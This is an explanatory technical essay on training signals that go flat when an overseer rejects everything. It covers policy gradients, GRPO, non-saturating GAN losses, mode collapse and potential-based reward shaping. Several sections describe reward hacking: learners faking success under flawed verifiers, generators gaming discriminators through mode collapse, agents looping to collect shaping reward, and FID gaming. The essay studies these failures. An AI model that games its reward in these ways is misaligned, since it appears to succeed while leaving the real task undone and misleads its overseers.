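# Keeping training signals informative when the overseer rejects everything, and whether this invites reward hacking

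## What can a learner take from an overseer that rejects everything?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It is now a standard stage in training language models, where the outputs are answers, proofs or pieces of code. The method depends on differences between scores. When a task is far beyond the system's present ability, every attempt fails and gets the same low score, so the scores give no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

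The system in training is the learner, or policy. Formally it is a probability distribution: for a given prompt it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities. Whatever scores the answers is the overseer. A person can do the job, but training needs far more scores than people can supply, so a program or a second model usually does it:

- A verifier accepts or rejects an answer, for example by running code against a set of tests.
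- A reward model gives an output a numerical score, having learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs.
- A discriminator learns to tell the learner's outputs from real data or from an expert's behaviour. Its score, D, is the probability it assigns to an output being real.

The number that reaches the learner is the reward.

### How a score changes the learner

A modern learner is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training estimates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the parameters raises the expected reward fastest, and takes a step that way. Up to notation, the step has the form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts at the core of policy-gradient methods:

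Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log π(y | x)

Here θ denotes the learner's parameters, and π(y | x) is the probability that the learner answers prompt x with y. The gradient ∇θ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more probable. The advantage A is the reward for y minus the average reward. Outputs therefore become more likely when they score above average and less likely when they score below it.

Subtracting the average reward makes the noisy gradient estimates steadier. *Part 3*, a chapter of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning, proves that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The proof uses the fact that a learner's probabilities always add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others. Averaged over the learner's own outputs, pushes of equal strength cancel exactly. If every output earns the same reward c, the expected gradient is therefore zero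 whether c is 0, −1 or 1, and punishing universal failure more harshly does not change it.

### Saturation and the flat signal

Suppose a learner produces two bad outputs, A and B. A neural network inside the overseer gives them underlying scores of −6 and −5, and the overseer rejects any output that scores below zero. Both are rejected, but B is less bad than A, so a learner that moved from A towards B would be improving.

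How much of this reaches the learner depends on the form of the reward. Many overseers pass the score s through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Others report only a verdict.

| Form of the reward | Output A | Output B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying score | −6 | −5 | 1 |
| Sigmoid of the score | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0.0042 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | −6.002 | −5.007 | 0.996 |
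| Accept-or-reject verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sigmoid row shows saturation. The underlying scores differ, but the sigmoid compresses the difference so much that almost no gradient remains. At −6 its slope is about a hundredth of its slope at zero, so a learner that follows the gradient barely changes. The difference is still recoverable because the sigmoid never maps two different scores to the same value. Taking the logarithm of the reward restores nearly the whole gap. The non-saturating loss, standard in image-generating networks, works this way.

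The verdict row is a flat signal, and rescaling can't change that, because a function applied to equal rewards returns equal rewards. Multiplying the zeros by a thousand or adding a constant leaves A and B tied. The overseer computes a difference between them, but the verdict leaves it out, so the learner never receives it. A verifier that runs a single test may never have computed one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for language models, has a rescaling built in. It samples several answers to one prompt and gives each the advantage (R − μ)/(σ + δ), where R is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the sigmoid values 0.0025 and 0.0067, the formula gives advantages of about −1 and 1, the same as for rewards of −6 and −5. It would magnify a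 difference of that size just as much if the difference were noise. If both rewards are zero, both advantages are zero. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that this holds for any group of equal rewards, because if every reward is c, the mean is also c and the numerator is c − c. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about three other methods, in which a prompt contributes no gradient if the learner samples no correct answer to it.

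An overseer that accepts everything has the same effect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "starvation" for training under a verifier that passes every answer because it checks only the final decision, not the reasons given for it.

Whether a training signal is flat depends on the learner as well as the overseer. The pass rate, p, is the probability that the overseer accepts the learner's answer to a given prompt. If p is 1 per cent and the learner samples eight answers, the overseer rejects all eight about 92 per cent of the time. An overseer that would accept a good answer therefore gives the same signal on most training steps as one that accepts nothing.

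### How little a near-uniform verdict carries

A training signal can be weak even when the overseer's rewards are not all identical. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any one prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the output and on the network. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a learner can be far from the best attainable behaviour and still receive almost no push towards it. Optimisers that automatically enlarge small gradients help little, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, and a prompt with near-identical rewards stays negligible beside the others.

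*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same line of work, distinguishes an overseer's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the overseer ranks in the right order. Reward variance measures how widely its rewards vary across the outputs the learner is likely to produce. The paper proves that the time the learner needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises this lower limit tenfold. A learner can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a much less accurate one. However, a model with low accuracy may reward changes that aren't improvements.

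A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores keeps every pair of outputs in the same order, so it cannot change accuracy. It changes only how strongly the learner responds to that order. Other repairs can change the order.

Information theory gives another measure of the loss. The essay *bits per sample* treats each verdict as the toss of a biased coin, which can carry at most −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) bits, where p is the pass rate. That is one bit at a pass rate of one half, but only about 0.011 bits at one in a thousand, because the learner could almost always have guessed the verdict. In supervised learning, which shows the learner the right answer, the learner gains more information the less probable it thought that answer was, and at one in a thousand it gains about ten bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a language model may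 receive a single reward, often binary, only after generating hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments). Bits do not measure usefulness, and a rare acceptance may teach something that no amount of ordinary text would, but only if one occurs.

### Four ways to restore a difference

Designers have four broad options when the rewards stop differing:

- They can rescale the overseer's score. This suffices for saturation and is useless against a flat signal.
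- They can add other reward, for instance for partial progress, so that two failures no longer earn the same. The technical name is reward shaping.
- They can train the overseer along with the learner, so that its standard reflects what the learner can currently produce.
- They can ease the task, by mixing in simpler problems or by first training the learner on worked examples, until some attempts succeed.

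The list is incomplete. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) also considers incentives for diverse answers, in the hope that one of them passes. This changes what the learner tries without changing the overseer.

Each option replaces the objective the designer cares about with something more tractable. Arbital's *Reward engineering*, a note from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, borrows its title from Daniel Dewey and uses the term for this kind of work, in which a proxy produced by machine learning replaces an objective that is hard to optimise. One of its examples is generative adversarial networks, in which a learner produces images and a discriminator tries to spot the generated ones.

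### What a good evaluation has to achieve

Christiano later posed the reward engineering problem in general form. An agent, A, produces a transcript of its actions. The designer turns the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A to maximise it. The designer can consult a second agent, H, which is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that A earns the most reward by behaving well.

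He describes three basic approaches. In direct supervision, H judges what A did, but A may know more about its own output than H does. For example, a picture that looks original may be a reworked copy, and to be sure, H would have to compare it with every existing picture. In imitation learning, H performs the task itself and A earns reward for transcripts that resemble H's, typically by fooling a discriminator. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer infers from H's behavior what reward H appears to be pursuing, and trains A on that. The inferred reward then acts as a direct supervisor and has the same difficulties as one. H's behavior also provides little evidence about situations H never enters.

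One of his examples shows how a sensible evaluation can leave a learner stranded. H stacks blocks quickly, and its tower stands 99 times out of 100. A is clumsier, and whenever it stacks quickly the tower falls. A ought to stack slowly. But H never does that, so slow stacking does not resemble H's behaviour any more than a collapsed tower does, and an imitator has no reason to discover it. (Christiano suggests that H might adapt its own behaviour towards A's, a scheme he calls meeting halfway.)

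His criterion covers only the best strategy, not how the learner reaches it. An evaluation can fully meet the criterion and still reject everything the learner can produce today. The four options above give the learner a way to reach the best strategy, but some of them risk changing which strategy is best.

### Two kinds of gaming

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward, the one used in training, unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy the same way. An overseer that rejects every possible output gives a constant reward, which is unhackable because no policy can raise it, but which also gives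 the learner nothing to learn from.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which a learner is hacking if optimising the proxy earns it less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. In the paper's traffic example, autonomous cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway flowing freely while cars on the ramps stand still.

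Both definitions rely on a fall in true reward, so they suit a learner that starts out competent better than one that fails every time. A learner that always fails has almost no true reward to lose, and if it discovers how to fake success, its measured reward climbs while its true reward stays at zero. A broader definition covers this case by treating gaming, or reward hacking, as raising the reward in ways that do not serve the purpose the reward stands for.

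A learner that games its reward may be exploiting an error the overseer had all along. For example, a program may pass every available test but fail on inputs the tests omit, which makes the verifier's acceptance a false positive. The learner may also be exploiting a flaw that the repair introduced. If a designer rewards a walking robot for each step towards a door but doesn't penalize steps away from it, the robot can collect unlimited reward by pacing back and forth. Submitting the suspect output to the original overseer can distinguish the two cases. The incomplete tests still accept the faulty program, while an overseer that checks only whether the robot went through the door still rejects the pacing. This check is less conclusive when the overseer itself keeps changing, because there is no single original to consult.

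Restoring a training signal can make the verifier's existing errors matter more, even if the repair adds none of its own. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a learner under a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. It sorts outputs into correct answers, hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and rejected answers. The expected reward is the combined probability of correct answers and hacks, regardless of the split between them. In the paper's equations, the speed at which the odds shift between hacks and correct answers contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the overall probability of acceptance. Other things equal, that factor is close to zero when the verifier rejects nearly everything, so a near-flat signal slows both hacking and learning, and restoring the signal can speed up both.

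They also prove that no correction computed from the verifier's record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers, because two worlds that differ only in which accepted answers are correct produce identical training records. Rescaling uses only that record, so this limit applies to it. Reliably reducing the inherited errors requires other evidence of correctness, such as audits of a sample of accepted answers.

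## How does a non-saturating loss restore the signal?

The standard example of saturation, and of repairing it by rescaling, comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator, which is the learner here, turns a list of random numbers z into an output G(z), usually an image. The discriminator gives every image, real or generated, a score D. In alternating steps, the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to pass its images off as real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, whose competition improves the counterfeits until nobody can tell them from real money.

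Along with a score, the generator receives information about how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This gradient can be computed because pixel values are continuous. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists this as a difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner receives only the reward. Words are discrete, so a GAN for text needs another method, such as treating the discriminator's score as a reward.

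### The two generator losses

A loss is a quantity that training is meant to lower. In the original minimax game, the generator is trained to lower the average of log(1 − D) over its own images, while the discriminator is trained to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a new generator's images look nothing like the real ones, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence and log(1 − D) saturates. They proposed training the generator to lower −log D instead, which is called the non-saturating loss.

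The size of the repair follows from a short calculation. Let a be the discriminator's underlying score, so that D is the sigmoid of a. The slope of the sigmoid is D(1 − D), and the chain rule gives:

d/da log(1 − D) = −D(1 − D)/(1 − D) = −D

d/da (−log D) = −D(1 − D)/D = −(1 − D)

| D | Underlying score a | Size of minimax gradient | Size of non-saturating gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
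| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both derivatives are negative, so lowering either loss means raising a. How an image must change to raise a depends only on the discriminator. For a single image, switching losses therefore changes just the length of the step, by a factor of 99 when D is 0.01.

A generator learns from many images, though, and its step is a weighted sum of their pushes. If one image has D = 0.01 and another has D = 0.5, the minimax loss gives the second fifty times the weight of the first. The non-saturating loss gives the first about twice the weight of the second, so the combined step can point in quite a different direction. *Gradients of GAN Objectives*, a technical essay, interprets 1 − D as the probability that the discriminator classifies a generated image correctly. On this reading, the non-saturating loss gives more weight to the generator's failures,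 as learning algorithms usually do, while the minimax loss gives more weight to its successes.

The last row of the table shows that the loss now saturates when the discriminator accepts an image. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, consider this sensible, because an image that the discriminator takes for real is already where the real images are. That assumes the discriminator is right. If it accepts a bad image by mistake, the generator gets almost no signal to improve that image until the discriminator learns to reject it.

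As with any flat signal, rescaling is no help if a is the same for every image close to the ones the generator makes.

### What the change costs

The minimax game is zero-sum, so the generator gains whatever the discriminator loses. With the non-saturating loss, the game is no longer zero-sum, and no single value function describes both players. The tutorial describes the motivation for the new loss as heuristic. The aim is to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing.

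A second drawback is that the two losses can rank generators differently, even though they rank any two images the same way. Suppose every image from generator A gets D = 0.5, while half the images from generator B get 0.9 and half get 0.01. The average of log(1 − D) is −0.69 for A and −1.16 for B, so B has the better minimax loss. The average of −log D is 0.69 for A and 2.36 for B, so A has the better non-saturating loss. Confident rejections greatly increase the average of −log D, so a generator does better by avoiding them than by producing a few excellent images. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, neither loss is an unhackable proxy for the other.

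Theorists describe the same change in terms of divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of real images, Q the generator's distribution and M the equal mixture of the two. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over images drawn from P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator outputs P/(P + Q), and that a generator playing the minimax game against it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence has a maximum of log 2, which it reaches whenever the two distributions don't overlap, so moving them closer together doesn't change it until they start to overlap.

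Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what the non-saturating loss minimises instead. If the generator's distribution Q and the real distribution P both have densities, and the discriminator is optimal for the current generator, the gradient of −log D is the gradient of KL(Q‖P) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The minus sign worried them because it appears to push the two distributions apart. They also noted that KL(Q‖P) heavily penalises images that look fake but only slightly penalises leaving out whole classes of real image.

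The minus sign is harmless. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that the expression is a rearrangement of 2KL(M‖P), which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The paper calls KL(M‖P) the softened reverse KL. The ratio M/P inside it explains both the strength and the weakness of the loss. Where the generator makes images that the data almost never contains, P is tiny and the ratio grows without limit, so a bad generator gets a strong training signal. Where the generator omits something the data contains, Q is zero and the ratio falls only to one half, so the loss penalizes omissions only lightly.

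This corrects the original GAN paper's claim that both losses lead to the same final state. The claim holds if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, since that minimizes every divergence. Shannon and colleagues tested a case where it can't, by training a generator that produces a single Gaussian on data from a mixture of two. Training with the minimax loss settled near the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while training with the non-saturating loss settled near a different point, the minimum of the softened reverse KL.

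### Is the larger gradient a useful one?

Arjovsky and Bottou made the more serious complaint that the restored gradient might be mostly noise. They first argued that a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a large image can reach only a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that real images probably lie close to another thin surface. Two such surfaces almost always overlap only negligibly, if at all. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and its output is flat around almost every generated image.

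They proved that under the minimax loss, the generator's gradient shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. To test this, they trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, and in the best case the minimax gradient fell by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps.

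With −log D the gradient doesn't vanish. For each image it equals minus the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator both are almost zero, so small errors in either can dominate the ratio. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled these errors as independent white noise. Under that model, each component of the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero. This distribution has infinite variance, and averaging over more images doesn't narrow it, so the gradient would carry no information about which direction to move.

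They conceded that independence is too strong an assumption. The noise model also makes D negative half the time, but a sigmoid's output is always positive. Written in terms of a, the gradient is 1 − D times the slope of a, so it can explode only if a changes steeply from one image to the next. The experimental result is harder to dismiss. As the new discriminator improved against the frozen generator, the non-saturating gradients grew larger and noisier, except when the generator had already converged. Following these larger, noisier gradients made the images worse.

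Fedus and colleagues replied that many published criticisms of the "standard" GAN apply only to the minimax version, although the original paper's code used the non-saturating loss. They considered two widely separated Gaussians, one for the data and one for the generator. The discriminator is almost flat around the generator's samples, but −log D amplifies the small differences in its output into a strong gradient, even when the discriminator is optimal.

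They then ran a thought experiment that Arjovsky and co-workers had used against GANs. The real data lie on a line, and the generator starts out on a parallel line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 however far apart the lines are, so it gives no useful gradient. The non-saturating GAN still moved its line onto the data. They note that this one success refutes the claim that the task is impossible.

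The reason for this success is still debated. Fedus and colleagues concluded that GAN training need not reduce any particular divergence at each step. Shannon and colleagues replied that the gradient in the example with the two Gaussians is that of the softened reverse KL, so the divergence view predicts that it will be strong. This doesn't explain the result for the parallel lines, because the softened reverse KL is infinite at every distance between them and has no useful gradient either. The more likely explanation is that the discriminator was imperfect. It was a small network with one hidden layer, and its underlying score could slope smoothly across the gap where a perfect discriminator would be flat.

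The limits that Fedus and colleagues report are consistent with this explanation. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no trouble, but with 100 the fit was worse than with one, five or ten. The non-saturating GAN was also the most sensitive of their models to settings such as the learning rate, and its fit could worsen in higher dimensions. The tutorial had argued for letting the discriminator overpower the generator and choosing a loss whose gradient does not vanish, rather than weakening the discriminator. That advice holds up to a point, but training the discriminator too far still seems to do harm.

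A strong gradient doesn't guarantee that training converges, either. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proved in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that non-saturating training is not locally convergent when both networks update simultaneously by gradient descent. In a toy problem whose data is a single point, even with infinitely small steps, the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the training time, so halving the error requires quadrupling the training time.

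### Mode collapse and overconfident discriminators

The best-known way for a generator to game its discriminator is mode collapse, in which it produces only a few kinds of image, all of which pass, instead of the whole range of the data as intended. An ordinary discriminator scores one image at a time, so it can't detect that the generator has made the same dog a hundred times. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common.

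The incentive exists under both losses. If the discriminator stopped learning, the generator would do best by mapping every z to the one image with the highest D. In practice, the discriminator learns to reject that image and the generator switches to another. The tutorial reproduces a toy example by Metz and colleagues in which the generator produces one cluster of the data at a time and switches whenever the discriminator learns to reject it. One remedy, minibatch features, lets the discriminator compare an image with others from the same batch and penalize it for being too similar to them.

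Shannon and colleagues think many GANs have poor diversity partly because the non-saturating loss penalises omissions only lightly. Goodfellow's earlier tutorial argued that the choice of divergence wasn't the cause, for two reasons. GANs trained to approximate KL(P‖Q), which penalises omissions heavily, collapse too. And even KL(Q‖P), which penalises them lightly, favours covering as many kinds of data as the generator can represent, while real GANs often cover fewer. The second reason seems decisive for severe collapse, which must come largely from how the two networks respond to each other during training. The loss can make matters worse when the generator is too limited to cover everything, but it doesn't make collapse inevitable. Shannon and colleagues found no substantial sign of collapse in the discriminator's scores for StyleGAN, a face generator trained with the non-saturating loss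 and a gradient penalty.

A generator can also exploit an overconfident discriminator. Neural networks tend to extrapolate, and can classify inputs unlike any in their training data with extreme confidence, especially inputs designed to mislead them. A generator that follows the discriminator's gradient is well placed to find such inputs. The choice between the two losses has little effect on this, because the slope of *a* determines the direction of the search and the loss determines only its speed.

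The tutorial recommends one-sided label smoothing, which trains the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real images and keeps the target for generated images at 0. The best discriminator then outputs 0.9 × P/(P + Q), which is its usual output scaled down. Raising the target for generated images to 0.1 would be a mistake, because the best discriminator would then give about 0.1 to images that the generator makes often and the data never contains. The score would peak around the generator's errors and reinforce them.

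Arjovsky and Bottou found a similar problem with one of their own fixes. Adding random noise to the images before they reach the discriminator blurs the two thin surfaces until they overlap, which restores a smooth gradient. However, the discriminator then isn't penalized for errors that lie exactly on the generator's surface, because noisy images almost never fall there. If the generator trains on its clean images, it can lower its loss by producing meaningless ones, so it has to train on noisy images too.

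### Losses that avoid the problem

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For two parallel lines, it shrinks steadily as they approach each other, so it provides a direction for training, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not. A Wasserstein GAN estimates this distance with a discriminator that outputs any real number instead of a probability, so there is no sigmoid to saturate. In the terms of *Gradients of GAN Objectives*, this loss gives every image the same weight, whereas the earlier losses weight each image by D or 1 − D.

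Without a limit, such a discriminator could indefinitely widen the gap between its scores for real and generated images by scaling them all up. The method therefore requires the scores of any two images to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the images. The first version enforced this by clipping the network's parameters to a small range. A later version uses a gradient penalty, which raises the discriminator's loss whenever the slope of its score differs from one at points between real and generated images.

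Fedus and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the Wasserstein distance or from the gradient penalty. They added gradient penalties to the non-saturating GAN, where the Wasserstein theory doesn't predict an improvement, and training became more stable and less sensitive to its settings. The penalised non-saturating GANs performed about as well as the Wasserstein GAN, with one discriminator update per step instead of five. Much of the gain thus seems to come from keeping the discriminator smooth, whichever loss the generator uses. On a dataset of celebrity faces, most settings of the non-saturating GANs produced less variety than the real photographs, a sign of collapse, while many settings of the Wasserstein GAN produced more, in some cases because its outputs didn't look like faces.

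In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) trace mode collapse to the use of a single boundary between accepted and rejected images, which lets a generator satisfy the loss by moving all its images just past that boundary. They instead adopt a relativistic loss, which pairs each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two. This keeps a boundary near every real image, so a generator can't satisfy the loss by clustering its images in one place.

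The paper proves that the relativistic loss doesn't always converge on its own. The remedy is to add two penalties that push the discriminator's slope towards zero, R1 on real images and R2 on generated ones. The target is zero because the discriminator should not push a generator that already matches the data. A penalty that targets a slope of one keeps pushing that generator away from the solution.

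The authors tested the combinations on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, measuring how many kinds the generator produced and how far its proportions were from equal:

| Loss and penalties | Kinds produced | KL divergence from equal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.0781 |
| Classic GAN, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.9270 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training diverged | – |
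| Classic GAN, R1 only | training diverged | – |

With the penalties held fixed, the relativistic comparison accounts for the 307 additional kinds. The penalties keep training from diverging. In theory, R1 alone is enough for the relativistic loss, but the proof covers only a generator that is already close to the solution, and a new generator is far from it.

On a standard set of 256×256 face photographs, the full system reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. Most of that improvement can't be credited to the loss. In the paper's step-by-step comparison, which used shorter training runs, the new loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05. The method had not been tested on large text-to-image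 tasks.

FID is open to a kind of gaming. It relies on a network trained to classify ImageNet photos, and some rival GANs build an ImageNet classifier into their discriminator. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this improves a generator's FID without improving how people rate its images.

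## When can extra reward be added without changing which behaviour is best?

When rescaling doesn't help, a designer can tell failures apart by rewarding progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, with a simulated rider that had to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

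A single round trip shows the fault. Suppose the rider is 5 metres from the goal, moves to 4 metres and then returns to 5:

| Move | Reward for approaching only | Reward for any change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 to 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Round trip | +1 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the rider loses by retreating whatever it gained by approaching, so a trip that ends where it began pays nothing.

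Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on reward shaping, gives a version in which the learner can either loop or reach a goal with a large reward. Four positions lie in a row. Each step between them gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, one step right and one step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so a learner that shuttles back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step to the left, the round trip totals −2, the same as with no added rewards.

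### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this observation into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state, meaning every situation the learner can be in. When the learner takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

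Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives i steps from now is multiplied by γ^i, and the sum of all these discounted rewards is the return. If γ is 1, F is the change in potential. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with F added exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one.

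The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode, one attempt from start to finish, that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The shaping rewards add up to

Σ γ^i [γΦ(s_{i+1}) − Φ(s_i)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

with i running from 0 to N − 1. Each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign when the learner enters it and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and both terms have the same discount. Only the two ends survive. The learner's actions cannot affect the starting state. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy. In an episode that never ends, γ^N shrinks the final term to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

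Take the rider at 5 metres again, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and set γ to 0.9. Three very different behaviours collect the same amount of shaping reward:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 5 |
| Alternate between 5 and 4 forever | 1.4, −0.5, 1.4, −0.5, … | 5 |
| Stay at 5 forever | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 5 |

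With discounting, a rider that loops can earn a little extra reward on each lap, but a rider that goes straight to the goal earns just as much extra in total. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the original reward alone decides which policy is best, and a near-optimal policy falls short of the optimum by exactly as much as before.

Brown University (2024) course slides explain that, in the undiscounted case, the extra reward around every closed loop must sum to zero. The total extra reward is then the same along every route between two states, just as every path between two points on a hillside climbs the same net amount. The designer can therefore assign each state a potential, which works like its altitude.

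Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal for some environment and some original reward. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* note that this result depends on being free to choose the environment. In a particular task, other bonuses can be harmless. If one choice earns 10 and another earns 1, a bonus of 2 for the second leaves the first best, but the same bonus would reverse the order if the gap were only 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A designer can use a potential without knowing how far the best policy is ahead of the others, but needs a rough idea of that gap to use any other bonus safely, and the gap is seldom known for a task that nobody has yet solved.

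### The end of an episode

Shaping most easily goes wrong through the surviving term γ^N Φ(s_N). Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, states in which an episode stops. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so the learner should choose the second. The designer assigns potentials of 1,000 to the first, 10 to the second and 0 to the state before them. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of both terminal states to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

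Grześ had earlier proposed a different remedy, giving no shaping reward on the last step. He later noted that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can have the same misleading potentials.

The condition also applies when a designer stops episodes after a fixed number of steps. The state the learner is in at the cut-off is terminal for that episode, so its potential has to count as zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

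A chess example from University of Edinburgh course slides shows the effect of setting the final potential to zero. A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss −1, and the designer adds 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. A player that takes eight pawns, two bishops and the queen and then draws earns 1.7, more than the 1 it would get for a quick win without captures. If the designer instead makes the value of the captured pieces a potential and sets it to zero when the game ends, captures still earn reward during the game, but the last move subtracts all of it. The draw is then worth 0 and the win 1.

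### What shaping changes for the learner

The theorem shows that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best, but a learner may still take a long time to find that policy. The extra reward can also help less than one might expect. Klassen points out that it lowers the expected return from state s by Φ(s) under every policy, whichever action the learner takes next. An action's advantage over the learner's average action in that state therefore stays the same, and so does the expected policy gradient.

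Shaping helps through its effect on the learner's estimates. Many methods keep a running estimate of the return that each action leads to, and update it after every step using the reward received and the estimate for the next state. If a task gives reward only at the goal, the estimates contain no information about success until the learner first reaches it, and that information then spreads back one state at a time. Shaping provides rewards from the first step. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner of this type makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with the potential included in its initial estimates, so the potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is. For a broad class of policies, learners set up in these two ways are also indistinguishable by their behaviour.

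The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would obtain from each state. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero and worse actions have negative values, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential in a grid where the learner had to reach the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return. In a harder version, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps for the whole task. They reported substantial reductions in learning time.

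A bad guess has the opposite effect. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance draws a new learner into dead ends near the goal. A learner that keeps exploring will eventually correct its estimates, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Even adding a constant to the potential can change early behaviour. In the bicycle example with γ at 0.9, standing still 5 metres away earns a reward of 0.5 a step. If the potential is 10 minus the distance, the reward is −0.5 a step. The best policy is the same in both cases, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will behave differently at first.

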